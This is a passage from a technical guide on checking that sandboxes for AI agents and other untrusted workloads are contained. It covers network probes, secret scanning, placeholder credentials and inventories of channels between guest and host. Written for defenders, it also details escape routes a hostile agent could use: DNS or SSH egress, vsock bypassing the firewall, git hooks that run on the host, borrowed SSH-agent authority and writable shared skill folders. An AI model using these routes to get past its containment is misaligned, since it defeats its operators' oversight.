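| UDP packets to the listener, over IPv4 and IPv6 | A filter that handles only web traffic | `eth0` recording and listener's log |
| Ping to the listener, over IPv4 and IPv6 | A filter that ignores ICMP | `eth0` recording and listener's log |
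| Lookup of a random name in the operator's domain | A resolver that forwards queries | Name server's log |
| Connections to the host's own addresses | A host service open to the guest | Replies in the `tap0` recording |
| Request to the metadata address | A rule that blocks the internet but permits local addresses | `eth0` recording, or a reply on `tap0` |
| Broadcast on the local network | An unexpected neighbour on the bridge | Recordings at the bridge's other members |

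The probe program should do whatever a hostile administrator in the guest could do, including ignoring proxy settings and configuring IPv6 by hand. Otherwise, the IPv6 attempts may fail only because the network offered no automatic configuration.

The test fails if any token appears somewhere the operator's plan does not allow. The operator judges this from the recordings and logs, and ignores the probe program's own report of whether it succeeded.

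### Why a failed connection proves little

The test image is trustworthy, so its exit codes accurately show whether a request completed. But a failed request doesn't prove that no packet got out, which is what the network test needs to establish. For example, the command-line web client curl returns an error if it rejects a site's certificate, even though it has already exchanged several packets with the site.

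A timeout is especially ambiguous because several causes look the same to the probing program. The host may have dropped the packet, as the operator hopes. The packet may also have reached the listener while a firewall dropped the reply, in which case the guest can send data out but not receive any. The listener may have been switched off, or the guest may have had no route and sent nothing. An immediate "connection refused" can be a worse result than a timeout, because the refusal may come from the outside machine itself, which would mean that packets can travel in both directions.

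The two recordings usually show how far a probe got. If the probe appears on `tap0` but its token appears neither on `eth0` nor in the listener's log, the host stopped it. If it appears on both interfaces, the path is open, whatever the guest received in return. If it doesn't appear on `tap0`, it never left the guest and so didn't test the firewall.

Anthropic has published a simpler test for a development container, which is not a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Development containers* says a start-up script sets the firewall rules and then validates them. In the copy of the script on CodeFactor, a code-analysis site, the validation tries to fetch example.com and allows five seconds to connect. The script exits with an error if the request succeeds and reports that verification has passed if it fails for any reason. In the copy on Glama, a directory of AI tools, the script then tries GitHub's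 API, which should be reachable.

This check would catch a firewall that had failed to load, and it takes only a few seconds. But the script runs inside the container it is checking and relies on curl's exit code, and both requests use HTTPS. According to Anthropic's documentation, the firewall also permits outgoing DNS lookups and SSH connections. A program could use either of these to send data out, but the two requests don't test them.

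### Positive controls

The script's request to GitHub is a positive control, a probe that should succeed. A test needs one because a request can fail either because the network is closed or because the probe is broken. If curl were missing from the container, the request to example.com would fail and that check would pass, but the request to GitHub would also fail and reveal the fault.

If a sandbox has an allowlist, the operator can probe an allowed destination and a forbidden one with the same program, using the allowed one as a control. If the sandbox should reach nothing, the operator can boot the same test image on a separate test host whose firewall lets everything through, and confirm that every token reaches the listener. Briefly opening the real host's firewall would also work, but somebody might forget to close it.

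Each protocol needs its own control, because a successful TCP connection does not show that the listener records UDP packets or that the probe program constructs its IPv6 packets correctly. The operator should also repeat the controls after the real test, because a listener that crashed during the test would make the later probes look blocked.

### How much a passed probe is worth

The value of a passed probe depends on how common open machines are and how often the probe detects one. Let p be the share of configurations that are open by mistake, and s the probability that the probe finds an open one. Assume that a closed machine always passes. An open machine passes with probability 1 − s, so the chance that a machine is open even though it passed is

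P(open | passed) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose p = 1% and s = 90%. These inputs are invented, and an operator would have to substitute their own. Out of 10,000 machines, 100 are open, and the probe finds 90 of them. The other 10 pass, as do the 9,900 closed machines, so 10 of the 9,910 machines that pass are open, or about 0.10%. A second independent probe would find 9 of the remaining 10, leaving 1 open machine among 9,901, or about 0.01%.

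The second figure depends heavily on the probes being independent. Suppose 90 of the 100 open machines are open to TCP over IPv4, and the other 10 only over IPv6. A TCP probe over IPv4 finds the first 90, so its s is 90%. If the operator runs it again, it finds the same 90, and the remaining risk stays at 0.10% however many times it runs. An IPv6 probe would find all 10. A second probe lowers the risk only by finding machines the first one missed, and repeating a protocol does little to find them.

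Probes that use different protocols can still share a fault. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the test program is broken and sends nothing. An open machine then passes both probes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5.95%, instead of the 1% that independent probes would give. With p still at 1%, the chance that a passed machine is open is about 0.06%, six times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the broken program. A positive control removes this part of the risk, so it helps more here than a third probe would.

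An operator can estimate s by deliberately opening paths on a test host, such as by deleting the IPv6 rules or adding the physical network card to the guest's bridge, and counting how many the probe finds. The estimate holds only for the kinds of mistake the operator thought to test. The share p is harder to estimate, though records of past failed checks would help. Machines built from one template tend to be open or closed together, so a 0.10% risk may mean a small chance that a whole fleet is exposed.

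### GitLab's self-printing test

METR's Hawk has no automatic probe, but GitLab, whose platform stores code and runs automated jobs on it, has published a probe that its customers can run to test the sandbox for GitLab's AI agents. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes this sandbox as application-level isolation. The sandbox wraps the agent's processes and sends their requests through a proxy, so it is a weaker boundary than a virtual machine.

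GitLab runs the test as a flow, which is an automated task that an agent carries out. The agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output as comments on an issue in the project, without choosing the checks or interpreting the results. One script reports the expected and actual result of each of 14 checks, and the other prints the raw output of the commands.

GitLab's report begins with a line that reads ACTIVE or NOT ACTIVE, because a flow can run without its sandbox. GitLab prints ACTIVE only if the sandbox's settings exist and an attempt to write outside the permitted folders failed. Processes in the default image run as root, so ordinary file permissions wouldn't have stopped the write, which suggests that the sandbox blocked it. The remaining checks compare the settings with the expected rules, write to permitted and protected folders, and request each of five domains in three ways.

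GitLab ran the test on 16 October 2026 in flexible mode, which lets a project add domains to its group's allowlist, and in strict mode, which does not. All 14 results matched expectations in both modes. They matched again on 17 November, when GitLab repeated the flexible run with a newer version of the script.

| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | Allowed | Allowed | Always permitted |
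| registry.npmjs.org | Allowed | Allowed | On GitLab's recommended list |
| pypi.org | Blocked | Blocked | On the project's denylist |
| example.com | Allowed | Blocked | On the project's allowlist, which strict mode ignores |
| httpbin.org | Blocked | Blocked | On no list |

The example.com row is more informative than the one for httpbin.org, which GitLab describes as the control. The same script reached example.com in one mode but not in the other, so the probe can evidently detect an open path, and the change of mode probably caused the block. The pypi.org result also showed that the denylist took priority over the recommended list, since the domain was on both.

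The test is good for finding out whether a customer has misunderstood these rules. It is weak evidence that the sandbox would contain a hostile workload, which could itself print ACTIVE and 14 correct results. All 15 requests also use HTTP or HTTPS through the same proxy, so they are closer to one probe than to 15 independent ones. The test project uses its own settings and the default image, so a pass is weak evidence about another project with a custom image or a longer allowlist. Customers can at least replace the five domains with their own and state the expected result for each.

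GitLab acknowledges that its test does not probe traffic to the local machine, link-local addresses or private networks, all of which bypasses the proxy. The cloud metadata service usually has a link-local address, so the test would miss a path to it. GitLab also acknowledges that it could not test the rule against reading SSH keys, because the default image has no SSH folder and an attempt to read one would fail with or without the rule. Creating a dummy key first would have provided a positive control.

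### Containment testing in malware research

Malware researchers have long needed partly open sandboxes. A bot, malware that takes orders from a remote controller, does very little if it can't reach that controller, but with unrestricted internet access it will send spam and attack other machines. Kreibich and colleagues wrote that researchers often treated containment superficially or ignored it. Their system, GQ, which they had run for six years, could forward, drop, slow, redirect or rewrite each connection, or divert it to a sink server that accepted any traffic and gave no meaningful reply.

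The researchers developed the rules for each specimen by experiment. GQ first diverted everything to the sink while they studied what the specimen was trying to do. They then allowed the narrowest set of connections that appeared safe and necessary and ran the specimen again, repeating this until it could contact its controller but do nothing else outside GQ.

However, GQ had no way to verify that the rules worked as intended, which Kreibich and colleagues called "a deficiency of our current system". They relied instead on hourly and daily monitoring reports that counted the connections GQ had forwarded, diverted or rewritten for each infected machine. One report shows 682 connections forwarded to a bot's controller and 144,997 attempts to send email diverted to the sink. An unusual number of forwarded connections could indicate a faulty rule. If the expected control traffic was missing,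 the bot was probably inactive, so the count of forwarded connections served the same purpose as a positive control.

The researchers also checked whether outside blacklists included their machines' addresses. In June 2009 they unexpectedly found machines infected with the Waledac spambot on one of these blacklists. GQ had allowed only a single test message, to a Gmail server, because the bots stopped working without Google's genuine greeting. The bots introduced themselves with a distinctive word, which Google recognised and reported to the blacklist's operators. GQ had enforced its rules correctly, but the researchers learned only from the blacklist that allowing the message was a mistake, and they stopped allowing such messages.

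Kreibich and colleagues took the general absence of blacklisting as a sign that their containment was good. It is reasonable evidence that the machines were not sending much spam, but a quiet data leak would not get them blacklisted. Blacklisting also reveals a failure only after the traffic has reached somebody, which is too late for a check that must finish before the workload starts.

The sink server is more useful for designing probes. In 2008, GQ's sink received unexpected file-transfer connections from machines infected with the Storm bot, and the researchers discovered that someone was using the bots to insert malicious code into websites. Articles at the time often said that bots of this type did not carry out attacks themselves, and rules based on that belief would have let the connections through. An operator who diverts blocked traffic to a sink can learn which protocols the workload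 tries and add them to the probes for later runs.

Later work aimed to make containment depend less on expert judgement. In *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, Alwabel, Shi and colleagues propose automatic containment that would let novices run live malware safely and understand the risk quantitatively.

Kreibich and colleagues wanted a tool that could read a set of containment rules and generate traffic to test them. They noted that such tools are difficult to build when the rules are written in a general-purpose language such as Python, which they used for GQ. Firewall rules on a sandbox host are much simpler, and reachability analysis already divides packets into the regions that the rules treat differently. An operator could send at least one probe from each region. In the earlier four-bit example, that means one packet from 0xxx and one from 1xxx, and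 the second would have exposed the missing IPv6 rule.

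## Finding credentials and borrowed authority

None of the network tests shows whether the guest holds a working credential. To check, the operator has to know how credentials get into a virtual machine, because each source needs a different inspection.

### Where credentials come from

| Source | How a credential gets there | What the host can inspect before the start |
|---|---|---|
| Disk image | Whoever built the image left a key in a file | The image's filesystem, read while the machine is off |
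| Copied workspace | The project folder contains a key, or its version history contains one that somebody deleted | The files to be copied and every past version of them |
| Environment variables | The host or the image's settings pass a key to programs in the guest | The start command, the boot configuration and the image's settings |
| First-boot configuration | The setup data includes a password, key or script | The data itself, which the host supplies |
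| Metadata service | The guest requests temporary credentials | Whether the guest can reach the service, and what it would return |
| Attached cloud role | The cloud provider has given the machine permissions | The role and its permissions, in the provider's management interface |
| Memory restored from a snapshot | A program was holding a key when the operator took the snapshot | The snapshot's memory file and the record of how it was built |

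People often publish images containing keys by accident. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) reports private keys and API secrets, which give programs access to online services, in images from public registries. The images' creators had copied most of the API secrets in from their own computers.

A copied workspace can contain secrets that no longer appear in its files. Git, the usual version-control system, keeps old versions in compressed form in a folder called `.git`. If a developer saves a key in one version and deletes it in the next, a text search of the project finds nothing, but a program in the guest can recover the key with a single command. The scanner has to search the history as well, unless the operator leaves `.git` out of the copy. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source agent sandbox that never copies `.git` or files with names typical of credentials,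 such as `.env` and `*.pem`. These exclusions would still miss a key pasted into ordinary source code. Mounting a repository read-only, as Docker does in its clone mode, protects the files from changes but doesn't stop the guest from reading them.

First-boot configuration is easier to check because the host writes it and the checker can read it before the guest does. Many Linux images run a setup program called cloud-init, which reads user accounts, keys and scripts from a small attached disk or the metadata service. Cloud-init also saves a copy of this data inside the guest, so a reused disk may still contain secrets from an earlier boot.

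Searching the disk won't reveal an attached cloud role, which is a set of permissions for which the metadata service issues temporary keys. If the guest is a microVM on a rented cloud server, the role usually belongs to the server. Removing permissions the server doesn't need from the role limits the damage if the rule blocking the guest from the metadata service fails.

Snapshots are easy to overlook because they write secrets that a program kept only in memory to a file. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes how the Lambda MicroVMs service starts an application while building an image and then saves its state. The snapshot includes the memory of every running process, the root filesystem and the open network connections. If the application generated a secret during the build, every machine restored from that image has the same secret.

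The host can search a snapshot's memory for credentials before restoring it. According to Firecracker's documentation, a full snapshot includes a complete copy of the guest's memory, whereas a "diff" snapshot includes only the pages that changed, so the checker also needs the earlier memory file. A text search can still miss a key that a program has converted to another format. It can also miss a key that spans two pages of memory, because those pages may not be adjacent in the file.

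*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposes that programs mark sensitive memory pages so that the guest's kernel erases them before a snapshot. This works only if each program marks every page that contains a secret. Taking the snapshot before any secret enters the machine is simpler and doesn't depend on the programs inside.

### Reading a disk image safely

The operator normally reads a disk image by mounting it, which makes its files appear as a folder on the host. Mounting an untrusted image directly is dangerous because the host's kernel has to interpret a filesystem that an attacker may have designed to exploit a bug. libvirt's security guidance warns that this could compromise the host's kernel.

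libguestfs' *guestfs-security* describes a safer method. libguestfs, a library for working with disk images, starts a small virtual machine of its own and lets the kernel there interpret the filesystem. A malicious image would have to exploit that kernel, then break out through QEMU or the library's own protocol, and finally gain administrator rights on the host. The library's `guestmount` tool then presents the files as a folder on the host:

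```
guestmount --format=raw -a disk.img -i --ro /mnt/inspect
```

The `--ro` option makes the folder read-only. The virtual machine should still be off during the inspection, since libguestfs' *guestmount* warns of inconsistent results if the disk is changing.

With `-i`, the tool looks for an operating system and mounts its filesystems where that system would. This relies on configuration files inside the image, and whoever controlled the guest may have left a partition out of them, so the checker should list all the partitions and mount each by name.

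The `--format=raw` option stops the tool from guessing the image's format. A raw image contains only the contents of the disk, so a guest can write anything at the start of it, including the header of a more complex format called qcow2. A qcow2 header can name a second file to read data from, and under a flaw reported in 2010, that file could be any file on the host. If QEMU guessed the format at the next start, the guest could read the host's file through its own disk. For genuine qcow2 images, the checker can print the header with `qemu-img info` and refuse any image that names an unexpected file.

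A mounted image shows only the files that still exist. Deleted files often remain in unused parts of the disk, which an administrator in the guest can read directly. Searching the raw image finds some of them, but copying only the needed files to a new disk leaves the deleted data behind.

The files are also dangerous to the programs that examine them. libguestfs lists a past flaw in which a tool for extracting icons from Windows guests could run an attacker's code on the host, and any image could be made to look like a Windows guest. The operator should run the secret scanner in a confined environment with no network access and treat its output as untrusted text.

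### How secret scanners work

Most scanners start with known patterns. Many providers issue keys with a recognisable prefix and length. For example, a long-term Amazon access key begins with AKIA. A scanner can match each kind of key with a regular expression, but this doesn't work for passwords that people make up.

Scanners also look for strings that appear random. A common measure is Shannon entropy:

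H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of 0, while a string of 16 different characters has an entropy of 4 bits. The scanner reports long strings whose entropy is above some threshold. This can catch keys of an unknown type, but it also catches file hashes and other harmless identifiers.

Live validation sends a suspected key to the provider that would have issued it to see whether it is accepted. It is the only one of these methods that tests whether a key is usable. Because it needs network access, it should run separately from the confined scanner and receive only the suspected keys. A rejected key may still work from another address or at another service. A fail-closed check should treat a key as live if the provider doesn't answer.

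An operator who knows which secrets to keep out can search for their exact values, whatever their format. Before starting a machine, Ghosh's sandbox rejects any workspace file, environment value or command line that contains a secret the operator has registered. This check gives stronger evidence than a pattern search, but only for secrets on the operator's list.

### How often scanners miss

Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested three scanners on 400 synthetic credentials (40 for each of ten types) and 700 harmless lines. She also ran them on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects.

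| Scanner | Synthetic credentials found | False alarms on the harmless lines | False alarms per 1,000 lines of real code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Autopilot | 100% | 17 | 0.034 |
| Gitleaks | 80% or 90%, depending on how realistic the credentials were | 0 | 0.208 |
| TruffleHog | 60% | 0 | 0.233 |

The table does not establish which scanner is best. Mishra wrote GitHub Autopilot, and she tested only ten types of credential and found no statistically significant difference between the tools. TruffleHog ran without live validation. It was also at a disadvantage because it looks for related credentials together, and each file contained only one. It never detected an Amazon key alone but always did when the matching secret was beside it. In a separate test with a realistic settings file, it found 82.8% of the credentials. Most of the false alarms from Gitleaks and TruffleHog in real code came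 from GitHub Autopilot's own repository, which contains many fake keys for testing. In the other three projects, Gitleaks raised 12 false alarms and TruffleHog 27, compared with 10 from GitHub Autopilot in all four.

Each scanner found either all 40 credentials of a type or none, so a figure of 80% for Gitleaks does not mean that it has an 80% chance of finding any given key. If the operator's keys are of a type that the scanner misses, scanning again will not help.

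A scanner can also miss a key because of the text around it. The tested version of Gitleaks detects most kinds of key only when they are followed by one of a few characters, such as a quotation mark or a space. It found an Amazon key between quotation marks but missed the same key in parentheses, as in `f(AKIA...)`. GitHub Autopilot did not report SendGrid keys that end in a hyphen, which would be about 1 in 64 keys if the last character is random.

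Results on real credentials were worse. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports a test on 194 credentials from production web applications. The scanner Titus found only 20.6% of them, though 78.4% of its reports were correct. JSluice found 32.0%, with 41.1% of its reports correct, and SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms. These rates may not apply to disk images, which differ from web pages. *SecretSifter* (2026), which covers a closely related set of 198 credentials, states that they came from a single organisation and that outsiders can't reproduce the results because the credentials are real.

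A clean scan therefore shows only that the scanner recognised no credential in the data it read. Some risk remains, as it does after a passed probe. If 100 of 1,000 images contain a working key and the scanner flags 80 of those images, 20 of the 920 that pass (about 2.2%) still contain one.

False alarms are a practical problem if the check blocks the machine from starting whenever it finds a possible credential. At 0.2 false alarms per 1,000 lines, a disk with five million lines of text would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The operator can review the findings in a base image once, record the hash of each reviewed file, and block later runs only for new findings.

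The operator can also plant a fake key in a copy of the image as a positive control for the scanner. The key should have a neutral variable name, because the name itself can trigger a detection. Mishra discovered this when an early version of her test stored every credential in a variable named SECRET. All the scans appeared to succeed because that word alone triggered the scanner's general rules, which hid the failure of the specific ones.

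### Authority without a secret

Even a perfect scanner would miss authority that the guest can use without holding a secret. For example, an SSH agent is a program that keeps a user's private keys and signs messages with them on request. An SSH server accepts a login from a client that can produce the right signature, so anyone who can get signatures from the SSH agent can log in as the user without seeing the key.

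Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that if the host has an SSH agent and `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` is set, Docker forwards the agent's socket into the sandbox. Programs there can request signatures but cannot read or copy the private keys. Docker's network policy still applies to outgoing SSH connections, so the operator can block logins from the sandbox. Even then, a hostile program could sign a Git commit as the user, and if the sandbox shares the user's working folder, the signed commit would appear in the user's own repository.

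A walkthrough on DZone shows how a credential search can miss borrowed authority. A user searched the environment variables of a running Docker sandbox for terms such as "token" and "password" and found nothing. But the sandbox's process list included a program that connected the sandbox to the host's SSH agent.

On the host, the checker should look for a forwarded socket and list the keys loaded in the SSH agent with `ssh-add -l`. If the task needs no signatures, the operator should turn off the forwarding. If the task does need them, a separate SSH agent holding one key made for the task is safer than the user's usual agent. The guest loses access to the socket when the sandbox stops, but by then it may have logged in to a server and installed its own key there.

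Docker lets sandboxed AI agents call tools that run on the host with the host's permissions. If one of these tools is logged in to a database, the agent can query the database without receiving the password.

### Replacing secrets with placeholders

A scan can miss a lot, so it is better to build the machine without any secrets in it. The operator assembles the image from known components, copies in only the files the task needs, and then scans the result to catch mistakes. If a task needs a service that requires a key, the host can give the guest a placeholder key.

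Ghosh describes the method in detail:

1. The operator gives the real key to a program on the host and binds it to exact host names, such as api.github.com, and to one request header.
2. The host gives the guest a placeholder, which consists of a label and 32 hexadecimal digits.
3. A program in the guest uses the placeholder as if it were the key. Its request can leave only through a proxy on the host.
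4. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do so because the guest trusts a certificate authority that the host created for this machine, and that authority is valid only for the bound hosts.
5. If the placeholder is in the bound header, the proxy replaces it with the real key and sends the request to the real server after verifying the server's certificate.
6. The proxy checks the response and removes the real key if the server has repeated it.

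If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It doesn't decrypt every connection by default, so a placeholder could leave inside encrypted traffic to another allowed host. This would do little harm, because the placeholder is useless without the proxy.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox while letting the agent use them seems more common than Ghosh suggests. Ghosh knew of no other agent sandbox that did this, but Varlock, whose own tool does a similar job, lists Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and Anthropic's sandbox runtime among products that already handle credentials at the network boundary.

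Limiting the replacement to one header is important. Docker normally overwrites only the authentication header, but it also has an experimental feature that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request to the chosen hosts. If one of those hosts stores notes, a hostile program could save a note containing the placeholder, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. The program could then read the note and learn the key, unless the proxy also removed the key from responses.

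The checker should confirm that the guest receives only the placeholder. In Docker's system, an add-on can set `passthrough: true`, which skips the replacement and sends a real login token into the sandbox. Logging in to some third-party agents from inside the sandbox also stores the real token there. On Linux computers without a password store, Docker saves the real keys in a file under the user's home directory. DZone warns that using the home directory as the workspace exposes everything in it to the sandbox, which would presumably include this file.

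### What the guest can still do with a placeholder

A placeholder prevents the guest from copying the key, but the guest can still use the key's permissions at the bound hosts. If the key allows it, a hostile program can delete a repository or run up a bill with a model provider. The proxy adds the real key to these requests because their destination and header are correct.

The guest can also use the access to send data out. Docker's built-in GitHub setting covers six domains, including gist.github.com, where users publish text. If the token permits it, a program could publish the workspace's contents there under the user's name. An operator whose task needs only api.github.com should bind the token to that domain alone, but the token may still allow the guest to create public content there.

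The operator has to review the permissions of every key behind a placeholder, as well as the list of hosts. Docker makes service keys available to all new sandboxes by default, so a sandbox may be able to use a key stored for another project. The command `sbx secret ls` lists the stored keys and shows whether each is global. Binding a key to one sandbox keeps other sandboxes from using it.

### Limiting the cost of a missed credential

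Any inspection can miss a credential, so the operator should also limit what a missed one can do, for example by giving credentials short lifetimes. The open route in the Claude evaluations went unnoticed for months, and a key could presumably go unnoticed for as long. A token that expires after an hour is useless to anyone who finds it in an old output file the next day.

Narrow permissions limit what a program can do with a token it uses within seconds, before expiry can help. For example, a token that can only read one repository can't be used to delete that repository or reach any other.

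An operator who discovers that a key has leaked can revoke it immediately. This is easier if each sandbox has its own key, because the operator can revoke one without interrupting the other sandboxes. LangChain offers sandboxes that access its platform through a service key. Narrowing the key's role also narrows the sandbox's access, and deleting the key ends that access.

A proxy's refresh interval does not limit how long a key stays valid. Docker can fetch a key from a password manager when needed and by default keeps it for 55 minutes before fetching it again. A stolen copy would still work after that for as long as the provider accepts the key.

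A reused sandbox can also acquire credentials after passing a scan, for example when a user logs in to a service from inside it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends managing the lifecycle of each sandbox so that secrets don't accumulate. The operator can scan before every start, or delete the disk after each task and restart from the reviewed image. Deleting the disk removes only the guest's copy of a key, so the operator still has to revoke any key that may have left the machine.

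## Listing every live channel between guest and host

A guest with no network card and no credentials can still exchange data with programs on the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxing coding agents on Macs, treats the sandbox's channel to its host separately from its channels to other machines. But if a host program forwards data between the two, the guest may have a route to the internet even without a network card. The operator therefore needs a complete list of the channels between guest and host, including which program is at the host end of each.

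### How vsock appears on the host

Vsock is the channel most like a network. Debian's *vsock(7)* describes it as "independent of virtual machine network configuration". Programs use it much like a network socket, but its addresses consist of a context ID (CID), which identifies the machine, and a port number. The host's CID is always 2. Vsock traffic does not pass through the host's IP firewall, so a guest can pass every network test and still have an open connection to a host program.

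The evidence on the host depends on the VMM. QEMU normally uses vhost, in which the host's kernel transfers the data and the VMM handles only control information, as Chromium's *virtio-vsock* explains. The connections therefore don't appear among QEMU's own sockets, but the checker can look through QEMU's open files for `/dev/vhost-vsock`, the device file that crosvm's *Vsock device* names for a similar VMM. Running `ss --vsock -lp` then lists the host programs that accept vsock connections. According to QEMU's *RFE*, a feature request, all guests on a host need different CIDs because the host's kernel keeps them in one namespace. A program that listens for one guest may also accept connections from the others unless it checks the caller's CID.

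Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, another VMM, connect vsock to Unix sockets, which let programs on the same machine exchange data and usually appear as files. In an example from Cloud Hypervisor's documentation, copied at phyllo.me, the VMM's socket is `/tmp/ch.vsock`, and a guest can connect to port 1234 only if a host program is listening at `/tmp/ch.vsock_1234`. The checker can therefore find the open ports by listing these files. It should also check who can write to the folder, because any program that can create a socket there can open another port while the guest is running.

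QEMU can also use a separate program to handle vsock. ManKier's *vhost-device-vsock* documents one that connects to QEMU through one Unix socket and to host applications through another. A checker that inspected only the QEMU process would find only the first socket.

Blocking vsock inside the guest is weaker than removing the device. In Hawk's Nitro sandboxes, which are microVMs on Amazon's hypervisor, a filter normally stops programs from opening vsock sockets. METR notes that 32-bit programs can still open them in the variant that supports such programs. According to the current Linux *vsock(7)* page, a machine's context ID (CID) may change when the operator moves it to another host while it is running, so the checker should repeat the inventory after a move.

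### Other channels and how to list them

The commands in the third column run in QEMU's monitor on the host. The elements in the last column appear in the output of `virsh dumpxml`, which prints libvirt's description of a running machine.

| Channel | What it carries | QEMU query and what to look for | libvirt element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vsock | Any data, between programs on each side | `info qtree`: `vhost-vsock` | `<vsock>` |
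| Serial console | Text, usually boot messages and a login prompt | `info chardev`: serial ports | `<serial>`, `<console>` |
| Guest agent | Commands from the host and the guest's replies | `info qtree`: a port named `org.qemu.guest_agent.0` | `<channel>` |
| Shared folder | Files | `info qtree`: `vhost-user-fs` or `virtio-9p` | `<filesystem>` |
| Clipboard | Whatever the user copies | `info chardev`: `spicevmc` or `qemu-vdagent` | `<channel>`, and `<clipboard>` under `<graphics>` |
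| Shared memory | Any data, with every program or guest that maps the same memory | `info qtree`: `ivshmem` | `<shmem>` |
| Passed-through graphics or other PCI device | Whatever the device can send or store | `info qtree`: `vfio-pci` | `<hostdev>` |
| Passed-through USB device | Whatever the device can send or store | `info usb` | `<hostdev>`, `<redirdev>` |
| Management socket | Commands that control the machine | `info chardev`: monitor sockets | Often none |

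libvirt lets an operator pass raw arguments to QEMU, and a device added this way has no element of its own in libvirt's description of the virtual machine. The checker should therefore also read two listings in the QEMU monitor: `info qtree`, which shows devices by the bus they are attached to, and `info qom-tree`, which includes devices without a bus.

Firecracker has far fewer devices. A request for `/vm/config` on its control socket returns the full configuration, according to the copy of its interface specification at API Evangelist:

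```
curl --unix-socket /run/vm1/api.sock http://localhost/vm/config
```

Firecracker's device table also includes a keyboard controller and a serial console. Both come with the machine without the operator adding them, so the checker has to put them on the list itself.

People use a serial console for boot messages, but a program in the guest can write anything to it. If the host saves the output, the guest can fill the host's disk or include control codes that act on the terminal of whoever reads the log. Turning off the console driver with a boot option doesn't remove the device, so whoever controls the guest's kernel can still use it. The host also has to treat a guest agent's replies as hostile input, even though the host starts each exchange.

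Clipboard sharing exposes data that nobody meant to send to the sandbox. A password copied on the host may reach every guest that shares the clipboard. Products offer the feature because users want it. Prasakis, for example, included clipboard image sharing in a comparison of coding sandboxes.

Device passthrough gives the guest direct control of physical hardware. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on sandboxing rogue agents, describes a virtual machine that was deliberately given the board's network controller. An operator can also give a guest a network connection unintentionally by passing through a USB phone or wireless adapter. Graphics cards and other PCI devices can read and write memory on their own, so the host depends on its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can access.

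The inventory should include management sockets, even though they don't normally lead into the guest, because any program that can connect to one can reconfigure the machine, for example by adding a network card to a guest that started without one. A monitor that listens on a TCP port is worse, because a guest that can reach the host's network address could use it to reconfigure its own machine. The checker should confirm that these sockets are Unix sockets that only the management software's user can open.

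### Treating anything unrecognised as a failure

The checker compares every device and open socket it finds with a list the operator has approved, and the workload does not start if any of them is missing from the list. Searching for devices known to be dangerous would be much weaker, because the search would miss any kind of channel its author had not thought of.

The comparison has to include settings as well as names. A shared folder may be acceptable if it contains one project and is read-only, but not if it contains the user's home directory. In the following invented example, the machine has two unapproved differences:

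```
Approved                               Found
virtio-blk-pci   root.img, read-only   virtio-blk-pci   root.img, read-only
vhost-vsock-pci  CID 3                 vhost-vsock-pci  CID 3
vhost-user-fs    /srv/job7, read-only  vhost-user-fs    /srv/job7, writable

virtserialport   com.redhat.spice.0
```

The last line is the port that the SPICE remote-desktop system uses to share the clipboard. A checker could easily pass this machine if it counted only network cards or compared only device names with a list of known threats.

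The device list comes from the VMM and the socket list from the host's kernel. On Linux, `/proc/PID/fd` shows every file and socket that process has open, and `ss -xp` and `ss -tunap` show which programs hold Unix and network sockets. The checker has to repeat this for helper programs, because the VMM often leaves shared folders, vsock or an emulated security chip to separate processes. It then follows each socket to the program at the other end, and the check fails if it cannot identify that program.

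METR applies the same rule to the settings that Hawk accepts. Hawk rejects any sandbox setting that nobody has reviewed, and the cluster rejects any new field in a workload's specification until METR has examined it. METR warns that this can block legitimate work, because a software update may add a harmless annotation that nobody has approved yet. A device inventory can also block legitimate work, because a QEMU upgrade may add or rename a device, and the operator must review the change before any workload can start.

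The host can at least record how much data passes through the channels it allows. On Hawk's Kata microVMs, METR records every byte that crosses the boundary, including the channel that carries internet traffic for a machine without a network card. METR terminates a machine when its recording passes about 8 GiB. This limits large leaks but would not stop a machine from leaking a password or key, which can fit in a few dozen bytes.

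### Shared files that the host runs later

An inventory entry for a shared folder doesn't show what the host will do with the files. Suppose an agent in the guest writes a script called `pre-commit` to the `.git/hooks` folder of a shared repository. The next time the user commits to that repository from the host, Git runs the script there with the user's permissions, even if the sandbox no longer exists. The guest can therefore run code on the host without exploiting a flaw in the VMM.

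Docker's *Security model* lists other files that run during ordinary development, including automated build settings, code editor task definitions, AI tool configuration, `Makefile`, and the scripts in `package.json`. Docker warns that Git hooks do not appear in `git diff` output, so a user who carefully reviewed the agent's changes could still miss one. Git's settings file, `.git/config`, can also name programs for Git to run during commands such as `git status`, so starting the review may run the attacker's program.

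An operator can avoid most of this by giving the agent a copy of the repository. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private clone inside the machine and cannot change the user's repository. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's sandbox, leaves `.git` out of its copy and returns the agent's changes as a patch. The host checks every file in the patch before it writes any of them. It rejects changes to build workflows, Git settings and some editor settings unless the operator passes `--allow-sensitive`.

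That list of sensitive files doesn't include `Makefile` or `package.json`, although Docker's does. Developers edit both often, so approving each change would soon become routine. Even a complete list would not make the returned code safe to run, because ordinary source files can contain the attack. It is safer to run the changed code in another sandbox first. Ghosh's example workflow for GitHub does this by running the agent's code in a job without secrets.

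An attack can also spread from one sandbox to another through shared files. Docker Sandboxes can share a folder of agent "skills", which are instructions and scripts for particular tasks. The folder is read-only by default, but if the operator makes it writable for one sandbox, an agent there can change a script that an agent in another sandbox later runs. Docker says that sandboxes sharing the folder are then inside the same trust boundary.

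### Tools that run outside the machine

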